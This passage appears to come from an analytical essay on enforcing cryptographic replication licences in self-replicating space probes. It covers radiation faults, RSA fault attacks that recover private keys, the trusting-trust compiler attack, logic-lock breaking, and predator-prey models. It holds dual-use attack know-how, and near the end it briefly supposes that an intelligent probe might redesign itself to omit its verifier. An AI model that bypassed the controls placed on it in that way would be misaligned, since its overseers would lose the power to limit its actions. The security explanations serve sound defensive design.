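A hardware fault can also make a probe build an unlicensed copy, even when nobody has forged, stolen or reused anything. Charged particles constantly pass through a spacecraft, and one that hits a memory chip can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, which engineers call a single-event upset. If such a fault makes the verifier enable replication without a valid licence, the result is a false acceptance.

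*Development of TRL5 Firmware for Tuning, Biasing, and Readout* (2022) describes a preliminary test that introduced upsets into the electronics of a space instrument. About 95% had no visible effect, 4% caused a temporary glitch, and 0.3% caused a lasting fault that would need repair. In a verifier, the effect of an upset depends on which bit it flips.

### Damaged data usually blocks copying

If one bit of a licence flips on its way to Probe 7, the hash of the message changes, the signature no longer matches, and the verifier rejects the licence. In the toy RSA scheme, a randomly damaged message has about a 1 in 33 chance of keeping its old hash. With a 256-bit hash, the chance is about 1 in 10^77.

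A flipped bit in the stored public key or an error in calculating a hash makes the probe reject genuine licences. The verifier accepts a licence only if two long numbers match, and random damage almost never produces a match. These errors therefore fail closed, although a probe with a damaged key may never copy itself again.

Short numbers lack this protection. Once the verifier has checked the signature, it compares the licence with the probe's own identity, clock and records, where a flipped bit often gives another plausible value:

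- In binary, 7 is 0111 and 6 is 0110. If the last bit of its identity flips, Probe 7 will accept a licence meant for Probe 6 at the same star.
- Losing the bit worth 512 turns mission year 1,000 into 488, and a licence that expired in 500 looks valid again.
- A single bit may separate "used" from "unused" in the record of child identities.

The designer can protect these values by storing a hash with each one and checking it before every use. The verifier should also repeat the signature check just before it turns on the constructor, because a bit of the licence can flip after the first check.

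### Why a damaged RSA key is dangerous

RSA is an exception, because a damaged RSA key can be much easier to break than the original. In binary, the toy modulus 33 is 100001. If the bit worth 8 flips, the stored number becomes 101001, or 41. Because 41 is prime, an attacker doesn't need to factor it. Anyone can compute 41 − 1 = 40 and use it to find the matching private key. With the public exponent 3, that key is 27, because 27 × 3 = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40.

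With that key, the signature on COPY TEN is 9. The damaged probe cubes 9 to get 729 and divides by 41. The remainder is 32, which is the hash of COPY TEN, so the probe accepts the message.

Flipping a single bit of a 2048-bit modulus can produce 2,048 different numbers. About three of them should be prime (treating them as random odd numbers), and a computer can quickly factor many others.

Jean-Pierre Seifert described this weakness in 2005. Gueron and Seifert (2006) then rejected the belief that checking a signature is inherently secure because it uses only public information. In *Flip Feng Shui*, Razavi, Gras and colleagues (2016) exploited the weakness by deliberately causing memory faults in stored public keys. The encryption program GnuPG then strengthened its checks on stored keys, according to VUSec's *Flip Feng Shui*.

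A natural bit flip in an RSA public key leads to copying only if someone also sends a licence signed for the damaged key. They wouldn't know which bit had flipped, but there are few enough possibilities to try them all. The probe can prevent this by keeping a hash of the public key in a separate memory and refusing to use a key that doesn't match. Quantum computers will break RSA, which gives the origin a stronger reason to avoid it. A flipped bit in a hash-based public key doesn't help a forger in this way, because they would still have to reverse the hash function.

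### How often bits flip in space

At a rate of 10^-10 upsets per bit per day, a 256-bit key left unrepaired for 10,000 years suffers on average

256 × 10^-10 × 3.65 million days = 0.093 flips,

which gives about a 9% chance of at least one. (This is arithmetic, assuming a constant rate and independent flips.)

Measured rates of bit flips vary widely. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) gives three years of data from JASON-2, a satellite in low Earth orbit. Curdt and Fleck (2015), in *Solar and Galactic Cosmic Rays observed by SOHO*, report 0.5 to 1.3 corrected flips a minute in the two-gigabit recorder of SOHO, a solar observatory outside Earth's magnetic field. Hansen, Hillman and colleagues measured about half the rate they had calculated for computers on Gaia, a star-mapping satellite.

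Manufacturers also publish error-rate limits for radiation-hardened memory. The limits in BAE Systems' *Radiation-hardened electronics* and *Monolithic 16M radiation-hardened SRAM* (2025) differ by a factor of 100. Texas Instruments gives a far lower rate for memory that corrects its own errors, but it calculated that rate rather than measuring it.

| Memory | Upsets per bit per day | Chance of damage to a 256-bit key in 10,000 years |
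|---|---|---|
| JASON-2 | 4.8 × 10^-7 | Almost certain |
| SOHO | 3 to 9 × 10^-7 | Almost certain |
| Gaia | About 1.7 × 10^-11 | 1.6% |
| BAE Systems, older specification | Below 10^-10 | Below 9% |
| BAE Systems, 2025 specification | Below 10^-12 | Below 0.1% |
| Texas Instruments, with error correction | Below 5 × 10^-17 | Below 1 in 20 million |

SOHO and Gaia both orbit far outside Earth's magnetic field, yet their upset rates differ by a factor of tens of thousands, so the choice of chip matters a great deal. The same chip would probably have a higher rate between stars, where the Sun's magnetic field doesn't block galactic cosmic rays. These rays caused 94% of SOHO's upsets over one solar cycle, and the background rate rose about 2.5-fold when the Sun was quiet and its field blocked fewer of them.

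Longer keys also suffer more bit flips. The largest ML-DSA public key has 2,592 bytes, so at 10^-10 flips per bit per day it would suffer between seven and eight flips in 10,000 years. The probe could instead store just a 256-bit hash of that key, and the origin could send the full key with each licence.

### Repairing the stored key

A probe can keep three copies of the key and take a majority vote on each bit. The vote goes wrong only if the same bit flips in two copies. If the probe votes once, after 10,000 years, the chance of a wrong key falls from 9% to about 0.01%.

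Rewriting the damaged copies after each vote helps much more, because errors then have less time to build up. The chance of the key being corrupted over 10,000 years is about one in a million with repairs once a century, and about one in 36 billion with daily repairs. These figures are calculated from a rate of 10^-10 upsets per bit per day. A dormant probe could therefore wake its memory system only once a century and still keep its key quite safe.

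The calculation assumes flips are independent, but one particle can flip several neighbouring cells. *Multiple Cell Upset Partitioning for Simulation of Soft Error Rates* (2017) compares its simulations with flight data that include single events affecting up to four cells. In NASA radiation tests, LaBel, Moran and colleagues saw one ion cause errors in part or all of a row or column. They also saw bits become permanently stuck. The three copies should therefore be on separate chips.

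SOHO's recorder uses this principle. Each chip holds only one bit of any 16-bit word, so a particle that damages one chip leaves an error the recorder can correct. The recorder checks every word about every 29 minutes when using its full capacity. Curdt and Fleck mention one report of a double error, in November 1997.

### The flipped bit that ended a public log

Repairing damaged data requires an undamaged copy or a way to recalculate the data. On 30 June 2021, Google's monitoring found an error in Yeti2022, a Certificate Transparency log run by the certificate company DigiCert. Certificate Transparency logs are public records of web certificates that let anyone spot one that an issuer should not have signed. Each log hashes its entries into a tree and signs the top hash. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, traced the error to one flipped bit in the hash of a single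 entry.

Andrew Ayer, who monitors such logs, thought a cosmic ray or something similar was the most likely cause. By then the log had signed top hashes that depended on the wrong value. To make the entry match them, DigiCert would have had to find data that hashed to that value, which would have meant reversing SHA-2. Chrome retired the log on 21 July 2021.

*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) predicted no impact on web users. Chrome continued to accept existing certificates recorded in Yeti2022 if another log still in service had also recorded them.

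The origin could make the same mistake when it hashes a fixed stock of licences into a tree. If a bit flipped just below the top, half the licences would never match the hash that every probe carries. The origin should calculate the tree on several different machines and compare the results before launch.

### The comparison, the decision and the switch

A verifier eventually reduces all its long numbers to a yes or a no, and a single flipped bit can then permit copying.

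If a fault leaves the output of the signature comparison circuit stuck at "equal", any signature will pass. This risk is greatest in reprogrammable chips, which store their wiring pattern in memory, so a radiation upset can change the circuit. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) considers a multiplier on such a chip with 134,000 sensitive bits. In a highly elliptical orbit, its worst-case average time between failures is 11.85 days. A comparison circuit can be smaller, but it has to work for centuries, so permanent wiring is safer.

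Upsets can also change the checking program. Leichter (2016), in *Flip Feng Shui*, a mailing-list post about the attack on stored keys, argues that an imprecise change to program code is much more likely to break something visibly than to help the attacker. This should apply at least as well to natural faults. Sahnow et al., in *On-Orbit Performance of the Far Ultraviolet Spectroscopic Explorer (FUSE) Satellite*, describe how one satellite contained such faults. Upsets damaged each detector's stored program about once every three days, and the flight computer reloaded it. About once a month, a more serious upset made a detector restart and turn off its high voltage, so it failed closed, typically losing a day's data.

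The final decision is harder to protect. Suppose each of the 10^11 probes needed to explore the Galaxy stores "no" as a single bit for 100 years, with 10^-10 upsets per day. Each bit would have about a 3.7 in a million chance of flipping, which would cause roughly 365,000 false acceptances if a flipped bit were enough to start construction. Gaia's processor bits flipped about 2,000 times as often as its memory bits, so a decision kept in a processor would be at greater risk.

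Each false acceptance adds one unlicensed child. If the child has a working verifier, the error does not spread, and 365,000 extra probes among 10^11 would hardly change the population. But some faults could enter the blueprint, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will, so a reasonable target is less than one expected false acceptance in the whole expansion. With 10^11 decisions, the rate per decision has to be below 10^-11.

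A correct decision is useless if the constructor's switch fails with the power on. A monitor that stops running can be just as dangerous. In *Open to a fault*, Sullivan, Sippe and colleagues (2022) recall an expert witness's testimony in a lawsuit against Toyota that one flipped bit could stop the task monitoring a car's throttle, causing uncontrolled acceleration. Nobody established what had corrupted the memory. The constructor's switch should therefore turn off unless the verifier keeps renewing its signal.

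### More than one bit and more than one verifier

The designer can store the decision as a pattern of several bits and treat every pattern except one as "no". If the stored "no" differs from "yes" in eight places, eight bits must flip to turn it into a "yes". At the rate used above, the chance of eight independent flips in a century is about 3 × 10^-44, so faults that affect several bits at once become the main concern.

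The best bit pattern for storing a "yes" depends on the chip. *Commissioning and Performance of the LHCb Upstream Tracker* (2026) reports that in a particle detector at CERN, 341,439 bits changed from 1 to 0 over three months and only 90 from 0 to 1. In a chip with this bias, damage would rarely turn a "no" into a "yes" made entirely of 1s. But in Gaia's memory, whole rows tend to drift to all 0s or all 1s if the computer stops refreshing them. A mixed pattern spread over several chips protects against both kinds of error.

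A longer pattern doesn't remove the problem completely, because the circuit that recognizes it still has one output. Several verifiers can avoid this if each controls its own switch and the switches are wired in series, so that power reaches the constructor only when every verifier accepts.

The table assumes that each verifier makes one false acceptance per million decisions, wrongly rejects 1% of genuine licences, and fails independently of the others. (The results are arithmetic.)

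| Arrangement | Expected false acceptances in 10^11 decisions | Genuine licences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 100,000 | 1% |
| Two in series | 0.1 | 2% |
| Three in series | 0.0000001 | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.3 | 0.03% |

Voting gives the best balance if false rejections are a serious problem. Gaia's computers use three processors, with hardware that compares their outputs and disables any processor whose output differs until it can be resynchronized. This hardware and error-corrected memory together fixed every recorded error. But a separate voting circuit could fail and enable the constructor. The designer can avoid needing one by building three parallel paths, one for each pair of verifiers, with two switches on each path.

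The weak point is the assumption that the verifiers fail independently, as it was for the holders of the root key. If one in 10,000 false acceptances has a cause that affects all the verifiers equally, about ten false acceptances will still occur in 10^11 decisions, however many verifiers the probe has. Design errors are a likely shared cause. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. He attributes only two to cosmic rays and at least 12 to the way the software stored or added entries. The verifiers should therefore use different chips and programs, preferably from different design teams.

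### Faulty signatures that reveal private keys

For a probe that issues licences, a fault can be worse than a false acceptance, because a miscalculated signature may reveal the private key.

Computers often speed up RSA signing by calculating separately with the two secret primes and combining the results. For COPY TWO, whose hash is 18, the correct signature is 6, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and 6 when divided by 11. If a fault changes the second remainder to 8, the combined signature becomes 30.

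Anyone who checks the bad signature cubes 30, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 6 instead of 18. The difference is 12, and the largest factor that 12 shares with 33 is 3, one of the secret primes, so this one signature is enough to expose the key.

Faulty signatures also expose private keys on the internet without deliberate interference. Sullivan and colleagues examined 2.7 billion signatures from servers using TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Nearly 2,000 were invalid, and 11 of those revealed three private keys belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu. The researchers suspect that a single failing hardware component was the cause. They recovered 127 more keys by scanning servers and searching older scans.

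Ryan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Passive SSH Key Compromise via Lattices*, found the same problem in SSH, a protocol for controlling remote computers. They used lattice mathematics to recover keys even though an eavesdropper on SSH can't see everything the server signs, a limit that had seemed to rule out this method. Among 5.2 billion records, they found more than 590,000 invalid RSA signatures, and more than 4,900 of these exposed a total of 189 keys.

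In the TLS study, about one signature in 245 million leaked a key. At that rate, signing the 5 × 10^10 licences needed for the Galaxy would leak a key about 200 times. This figure only illustrates the scale, since a few faulty devices can dominate such counts. A probe can't take back a radio signal, so anyone who records one bad signature can use the key until a revocation arrives.

The usual remedy is for the signer to check each signature before sending it. Baidu added this check, which Ryan and colleagues call simple and effective.

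Checking that a signature is valid before sending it does not catch every fault in SLH-DSA. The scheme uses layers of hash trees, in which one-time keys sign the top hashes of the trees below. If a fault changes part of a lower tree, a one-time key may sign the wrong top hash, and the complete signature can still be valid. When the same key later signs the correct hash, it has signed two different messages, which can help a forger. A probe should therefore calculate each SLH-DSA signature twice, on separate hardware, and send it only if the results match.

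### Will designers pay for accurate copying?

*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) argues that designers will deliberately build probes that copy themselves imperfectly. Machines cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy, so a slightly defective factory builds a worse one. This can happen "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers.

In his toy model, a probe's working quality after n generations is S = q^n, and building the next copy takes k/(S − 0.1) years. He sets q to 0.95, a loss of 5% per generation, and k to 425, so that the first copy takes 500 years. Construction slows with each generation and becomes impossible at the 45th, when S falls below 0.1. With stars five light-years apart, the expansion never gets beyond 225 light-years.

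Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid this, as living cells do. He thinks they wouldn't want to, because greater accuracy means more inspections, more rejected parts and slower copying. Designers who live for a few thousand years at most would gain little from probes that reach distant stars later.

That account of their motives doesn't fit an origin that creates a licensing system meant to last for millennia. Also, the losses multiply only if each factory inherits its parent's errors, and a probe could check its measuring tools against the wavelength of light from a particular atom, since that wavelength is the same at every star.

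Designers might accept the generational decline in Kowald's model for most of the machinery and demand much greater accuracy from the verifier, which would be a tiny part of a 107,000-ton probe. But the same declining factory has to build the next verifier. Suppose the verifier's false-acceptance rate starts at 10^-12 and doubles each generation. By generation 37, it would exceed 10%, while the rest of the probe would still have 15% of its original quality. In Kowald's model that is enough to build a copy, so the probe could still replicate after its verifier had become dangerously unreliable.

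The parent could test each new verifier with invalid licences before activating the child. The verifier would have to reject about 3 × 10^11 of them in a row to establish with 95% confidence that its false-acceptance rate is below 10^-11. At 1,000 tests a second, this would take 9.5 years, which is short compared with the 500 years or more needed to build each copy in Kowald's model. The test would detect a badly made verifier, but it could not rule out later failures, such as radiation damage a century after activation.

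## Replicators built without a verifier

Testing a new verifier helps only if the builder wants it to work. If the builder leaves the verifier out, there is nothing to test, and no signature scheme can restrict the resulting replicator.

### The bypass argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A signature constrains only a machine that checks it.
2. A constructor that can build a probe with a verifier can build the same probe without one.
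3. No physical step of construction uses the signature. Steel melts at the same temperature whether or not anyone has signed the order.

If all three hold, even an unforgeable signature limits only the number of probes that still check signatures, not the total number of probes.

Von Neumann's theory supports the second premise. Rocha (2025) explains in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* that von Neumann added a fourth device, D, to his constructor, copier and control. D can be anything that doesn't disturb the other three. If a mutation changes the description of D, the child has the altered D and passes it on. A verifier is such a device. The other three work without it, so a blueprint that omits it still describes a machine that can reproduce.

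### Constructors that refuse unsigned blueprints

A designer could build the signature check into the constructor, so that it refuses any blueprint the origin hasn't signed, including one with the verifier deleted. This works if the constructor is sound, but in a line of probes each constructor builds the next, so the check also depends on every earlier constructor being sound.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why that matters. In Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the example is a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into machine code. Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so each version translates the next. Thompson proceeded in three steps:

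1. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew.
2. He made it recognize when it was translating a compiler, and insert both changes into the new one.
3. He translated this version once, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source code.

The source code was then clean, so reading it could not reveal the changes, but they were still in every compiler made from it and in every login program. Thompson adds that such a change is harder to detect at lower levels, and almost impossible to detect in a processor's microcode.

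In a probe, the blueprint corresponds to the source code and the constructor to the compiler. A saboteur could alter one constructor so that it left the verifier disconnected in every child it built and made the same alteration to the child's constructor. The blueprint would not change, so its hash would match the origin's signature in every generation. In von Neumann's scheme, offspring inherit only changes to the blueprint, but Thompson's method lets them inherit a change to the constructor as well.

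The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for hidden changes in compilers. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is unaltered, it should produce exactly the same file from its own source. A mismatch reveals a hidden change, but the test can miss a change that both compilers contain. The origin could run a similar test before launch by having two independent factories build the first constructor. But two physical machines never match exactly, so inspectors would have to decide which differences matter. A lone probe at a distant star could not make this comparison because it has no second factory.

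The origin could also use Thompson's trick, with a constructor that adds a verifier to every probe whether or not the blueprint includes one. A thief who stole one of these constructors and a blueprint edited to remove the verifier would still get probes with verifiers. But the thief could build a first constructor with ordinary machine tools, as the origin had to.

### Probes that cannot make their own controls

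The bypass argument depends on a very capable constructor, which nobody has yet. By 2022 Ellery had demonstrated 3D-printed electric motors but not active electronics. Ellery and Eiben planned to use vacuum tubes. Vacuum tubes are bulky, and even a modest processor has about 2,200 logic gates, so the two researchers replaced general-purpose computers with small neural circuits whose behaviour is fixed in advance.

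However, a limited constructor does not stop a probe from omitting the verifier. Any factory that can make the computer needed to check a signature can also make the parts to bypass the check, which may be only a wire from the power supply to the constructor. The limit must therefore cover something the rest of the probe needs, such as the processors that control mining and smelting. If the origin supplied those processors, the probe would depend on deliveries across light-years, as with the "vitamins" considered earlier, and the origin's control would come from the deliveries rather than the signature.

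Ellery and Eiben also consider the extreme case, in which one central factory makes every machine and nothing else can reproduce. Its operators can end production by closing it, although existing machines keep working. This design gives up exponential growth, which is the reason for building self-replicating probes. Putting factories at every star doesn't help, because probes would have to build them.

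### Turning permission into an ingredient

An ordinary licence only grants permission, because the constructor could build a copy without it. The designer could make it necessary for replication by encrypting an essential part of the blueprint and putting the decryption key in the licence.

This is a strong defence against accidents. One flipped bit can change a stored "no" into a "yes", but random damage has only about a 1 in 10^77 chance of producing a particular 256-bit key. Even a fault that bypassed the verifier would leave the constructor with instructions it couldn't read.

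This defence is much weaker against a builder who wants to make extra copies. A probe that keeps the key, or records what its tools did, can build a second child without another licence. The origin could program the probe to erase both, but a builder can leave out that safeguard too. Failing to erase them by accident would have the same effect, so the origin should use a new key for each child and have the probe erase each key in several independent ways.

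Orion's Arm's *Bicameral von Neumann Machine Architecture*, a work of science fiction, describes one answer: a form of broadcast control in which the replicators have far too little memory to store the design they receive. The fictional engineers add further safeguards because rogue machines might pool their memories or build larger ones. The second risk applies to a probe that can build a 107,000-ton spacecraft, since it could certainly build a larger memory.

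#### Chips that need a key from their designer

Chip designers have a similar problem. They send their plans to a factory that could secretly make extra chips and sell them. In 2007 Alkabani and Koushanfar, in *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security*, proposed locking every chip until its designer activates it:

1. The designer adds many useless states to the chip's control circuit. In their small example, five working states become 32.
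2. When the chip first powers up, random manufacturing differences put it in one of the added states.
3. The factory reads this state and sends it to the designer.
4. The designer, who knows how the states connect, sends back a sequence of inputs that leads to the working state.

Someone who guesses the inputs may end up in a "black hole" state, which has no way out. The number of added states also has to be very large, because a chip that powers up in a random state could start unlocked. In the small example, which has 32 states, this would happen to 16% of chips.

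A child probe could start in its own locked state and wait for the origin to send the matching sequence. The sequence wouldn't unlock a sibling, so keeping it would be less useful than keeping a decryption key. But the scheme assumes the factory can't work out how the states connect, even though it makes the circuit. Here the factory is a probe with the whole blueprint and possibly centuries to study it.

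Logic locking is a related technique in which the designer adds key inputs to a circuit so that it computes correctly only with the right key. Attackers have broken many of these locks. *SRCLock* (2018) describes how researchers took minutes to break locks that designers had claimed would take years or decades.

In a toy example, a circuit should output 1 only when inputs a and b are both 1. Each bit of a two-bit key inverts one of the inputs when that bit is 1, so the correct key, 00, inverts neither. The attacker sets both inputs to 1 on an unlocked chip and sees a 1. Only the key 00 gives that result, so this single test eliminates all three wrong keys. For real circuits, the attacker uses a program that solves logic puzzles to find inputs that eliminate wrong keys.

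Later designs make the attacker eliminate wrong keys one at a time, according to *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026). In the simplest version, if each input can expose only one wrong key and there are as many inputs as keys, an average wrong key corrupts the output for only about one input. A chip with the wrong key then works almost perfectly, so a constructor with such a lock could probably build a probe without the right key. The attacker also needs an unlocked chip for comparison, which a probe has as soon as it receives its first licence.

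#### Whether a program can hide its own check

A lock of this kind would be much stronger if the builder could run the design without understanding it. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can read it. In its strongest form, a "virtual black box", the scrambled code reveals nothing that a user couldn't efficiently learn by running it. A thief would then have no general way to find and remove the licence check.

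Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper first presented in 2001, prove that no method can do this for every program. The proof starts with two programs that share two secret numbers, α and β:

- The first returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
- The second takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and reports whether the result is β.

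Someone who can only run the first program sees only zeros unless they guess α. Someone who has its code, however well scrambled, can feed it to the second program and get a "yes". The code therefore reveals something that running it would not. Barak and colleagues combine the two into one program. They also construct programs whose original source code anyone can recover from any working version, and signature schemes whose private key anyone can extract from any program that signs. The origin shouldn't assume, then, that obfuscation can hide a delegate key inside a probe.

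Later results close some of the gaps. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) shows that storing the scrambled program as a quantum state doesn't help. In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) show that virtual black boxes are impossible for much more ordinary programs, including encryption algorithms, if the attacker may have certain extra information. Their result assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation, the weaker kind that one-shot signatures rely on, exists for all programs.

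The workings of some simple programs can still be hidden, and Barak and colleagues call their own counterexample somewhat contrived. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) gives the example of point functions, which accept one secret input and reject everything else, like a password check. But a thief could bypass such a check without understanding it, by cutting the wire that carries its answer.

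Even a perfect black box would not make a licence single-use. After receiving a valid licence, the box would have to send the tools usable instructions, which the builder could record and reuse. Barak's theorem rules out one general defence, but a determined builder's ability to record the instructions is a more basic problem.

### Four routes to a missing verifier

Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* distinguishes machines that go out of control on their own from machines that somebody hijacks. The causes of a missing verifier are worth dividing further, because each defence works against only some of them.

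| Route | Signatures | Encryption | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copying error removes the check | Effective while a working verifier still checks the blueprint's hash | Turns most damaged instructions into noise | Repairs nearly all damaged data |
| Selection favours variants without the check | No effect on a variant that has lost it | Leaves fewer working variants | Leaves fewer variants |
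| A rival builds from a stolen design | No effect | Delays a rival who lacks the key | No effect |
| A probe redesigns itself | No effect if the new design omits the check | No effect if the probe can read its design | No effect |

Copying errors are the easiest to control. Suppose that changing any one of 1,000 bits in the blueprint would disable the verifier and harm nothing else. Ellery and Eiben consider an error rate of one bit in 10^15 desirable. At that rate, if errors are independent, the 10^11 replications needed to explore the Galaxy would produce an average of about 0.1 such errors (1,000 × 10^-15 × 10^11). Checking the blueprint's hash before construction would reduce that number much further.

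Error correction protects data but does not protect tools. Kowald compares a probe's factory with ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins, including those in new ribosomes. If their accuracy is below a critical threshold, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses. Above the threshold, the error rate settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells. An origin that commits enough resources to accuracy could therefore stop its factories from declining. A badly made tool could still spoil every verifier it makes, and if it also spoiled the tool that made its successor, the defect would spread in much the same way as Thompson's hidden change.

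Once a variant exists, selection can act on it without anyone intending the result. Ellery's study of cell division shows how a limit on copying can fail. Human cells lose a little of the protective caps on their chromosomes each time they divide, and typically stop after about 50 divisions. Reproductive cells avoid this limit with telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the caps, and cancer cells can use it too. A probe's blueprint similarly includes a way to reset its limit, because it describes how to make a new verifier with an empty usage record.

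Ellery points out that cells multiply by default because they evolved to, but machines need not be built that way. A constructor whose power is off by default is therefore safer, but only as long as its blueprint still includes the power switch.

A rival who captures a probe and extracts its blueprint can delete the verifier, without needing a mutation, and start a new line with their own tools. The original error-correcting codes will then preserve the edited blueprint as faithfully as they preserved the licensed one. Encryption may keep the design from the rival for a time, but a probe has to contain some of the design in readable form during construction.

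A probe able to adapt its blueprint to unfamiliar ore might also be able to design a child without a verifier. An intelligent controller might choose to obey its licence, but signatures can't stop it from building such a child if it doesn't. Wiley treats a probe's intelligence as a safeguard because the probe could recognize defective offspring, but the same intelligence would make it better at redesigning itself.

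### Why the unlicensed line grows faster

A probe without a verifier never loses a valid opportunity to copy itself and never waits for a message. On the figures used earlier, an unlicensed probe leaves 1.6 working successors on average, and a licensed one leaves 1.44 if 90% of its attempts go ahead. Suppose also that construction takes 425 years and flight takes 100, and that licensed probes wait another 210 years for possible revocations. One unlicensed probe among 1,000 licensed ones would then have as many descendants as all the others after about 17,300 years. (This is arithmetic, assuming that ore and stars don't run out and that each parent eventually wears out.)

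The origin's stop order makes the imbalance worse, because only probes with working verifiers obey it. Those built without one keep copying and take over the stars that the others would have reached.

Once nearby stars are occupied, speed matters more than the number of children. With hops of 10 light-years, the unlicensed frontier advances at about 0.019 times the speed of light and the licensed one at about 0.014. Over 100,000 years, the unlicensed probes would spread about 540 light-years further than the licensed ones.

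### When mutated probes eat the others

Unlicensed probes could also take apart licensed ones for their materials. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that mutant "predators" might limit the spread of self-replicating probes. Wiley replied that the predators couldn't catch an expanding frontier, because they too would have to stop at each star to copy themselves.

That reply is weaker if licensed probes wait for revocations. At the speeds above, an unlicensed predator line that started 1,000 light-years behind the licensed frontier would catch it after about 184,000 years. Wiley's other point still holds, because a predator line moving in one direction wouldn't reach probes that had spread in others.

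Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated both populations around 500 stars. He used the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of how predator and prey populations change. Leaving out travel between stars, they are

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = b′PR − d′P

where R is the number of prey, P is the number of predators, and K is the largest number of prey that a star can support. The prey multiply at rate b and lose members when they meet predators. The predators multiply only by consuming prey, and die at rate d′.

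The predator population stops changing when R = d′/b′. With Forgan's main settings, this is 1,000 prey around each star. Predators therefore keep the prey about 95% below their maximum of 20,000 per star, but half a million remain across the 500 stars (calculated from his settings, ignoring travel). Forgan concludes that predation doesn't reduce the population enough to explain why we see no probes. The equilibrium number of prey doesn't depend on how quickly they copy themselves. In this model, a slow licensing system would therefore reduce the number of predators but not the number of licensed probes.

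Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that a mutant predator could still mine asteroids. They add a term that lets predators grow without prey. Predator numbers then rise until the original probes are lost faster than they can copy themselves, and the originals die out. This happens even if the mutation occurs only once. Their assumption is more realistic for a probe that has only lost its verifier, since it would still have all its mining equipment.

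The two models also suggest that it would be hard to eliminate unlicensed probes by sending hunters after them. Hunters that depended on their prey for materials would start to die out before they had removed every unlicensed probe. If hunters could mine for themselves, they might remove them all, but the origin would then have a second expanding population to control.

Chen and colleagues also warn against a "kill code" that stops a probe from gathering resources once it has mutated too far to recognize its relatives. They think linking the two functions makes a single mutation more likely to alter both, but they don't calculate how likely this is. They treat exponential growth by mutants as a success because it continues the exploration, whereas replication licences are meant to prevent it.

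Linking the constructor to the verifier can help prevent accidental damage from producing a replicator without a verifier. Rocha describes a trade-off between designs that tolerate changes and can evolve, and designs so sensitive to damage that most changes destroy them. A designer who wants few viable mutants should choose the fragile kind and make the constructor depend on the verifier in many places. Most accidental damage to the verifier would then leave a probe unable to build anything, although a competent engineer with the blueprint could still separate the constructor from the verifier.

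## Who controls expansion when copying needs a licence

Even if every probe had a working verifier, whoever holds the root key would still decide which licences to sign. This gives the keyholder origin control, the power to decide whether probes spread and where they go. The main worry about origin control is value lock-in, in which one set of values stays in force for a very long time.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers the definition of lock-in that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in *AGI and Lock-in* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). On their definition, global value lock-in happens at the moment when powerful actors, who might previously have adopted many different values, all come to hold values from a much smaller set and become very unlikely to adopt any others.

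Society can keep changing in other ways after lock-in. MacAskill rejects the idea that lock-in is a state nobody can escape, because rulers may be able to change course but never want to.

### From control to lock-in

The argument that origin control leads to lock-in has three premises:

1. Only licensed probes spread.
2. The key holder decides which probes get a licence.
3. The key holder's values stay the same.

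If all three hold, one set of values decides where probes go for as long as the expansion lasts.

#### Colonies with their own shipyards

A settled colony with factories can build ships that have no verifier, for the reasons given in the bypass argument. The economist Robin Hanson explains in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* why a central government would fear this. If it had spent centuries managing economic competition, population growth and changes in people's values, independent colonies could undo that work and outcompete the industries at home. They would also lower the status of the people in charge.

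Hanson expects such a government to ban colonies or keep them under tight control. He thinks tight control would be very hard, because a single group of descendants that escapes and keeps expanding can cancel all the other successes. (His essay is openly speculative. He also suggests that some UFOs could be visitors from a civilization that banned its own expansion.)

While probes are the only ships, licensing would make a ban on expansion much easier, since an origin that wants no expansion can refuse to sign any licences. A ban gets harder once people or machines at other stars can build their own ships. Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that if nothing travels faster than light, a selection effect may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. On the figures used earlier, the unlicensed frontier advances about a third faster than the licensed one, so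 selection would favour colonists who expand without the origin's licence.

The origin might not need to control copying forever, though. MacAskill considers the possibility that star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case the first settlers could keep them indefinitely. Licensing would then have to work only until licensed probes had claimed every star. But the origin would find it just as hard to conquer a colony that rejected its control.

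#### Delegates who make their own decisions

If a station 50,000 light-years away misuses its key, the origin's revocation arrives at least 100,000 years later, and the origin has little other control over the station at that distance.

Giving distant colonists a share in central decisions doesn't help much because, as Hanson points out, they can't take part as equals without greatly slowing the whole process. A commenter on his essay asks why a governor with a garrison 25 light-years from home would obey, when replacements and supplies would arrive generations after anyone asked for them.

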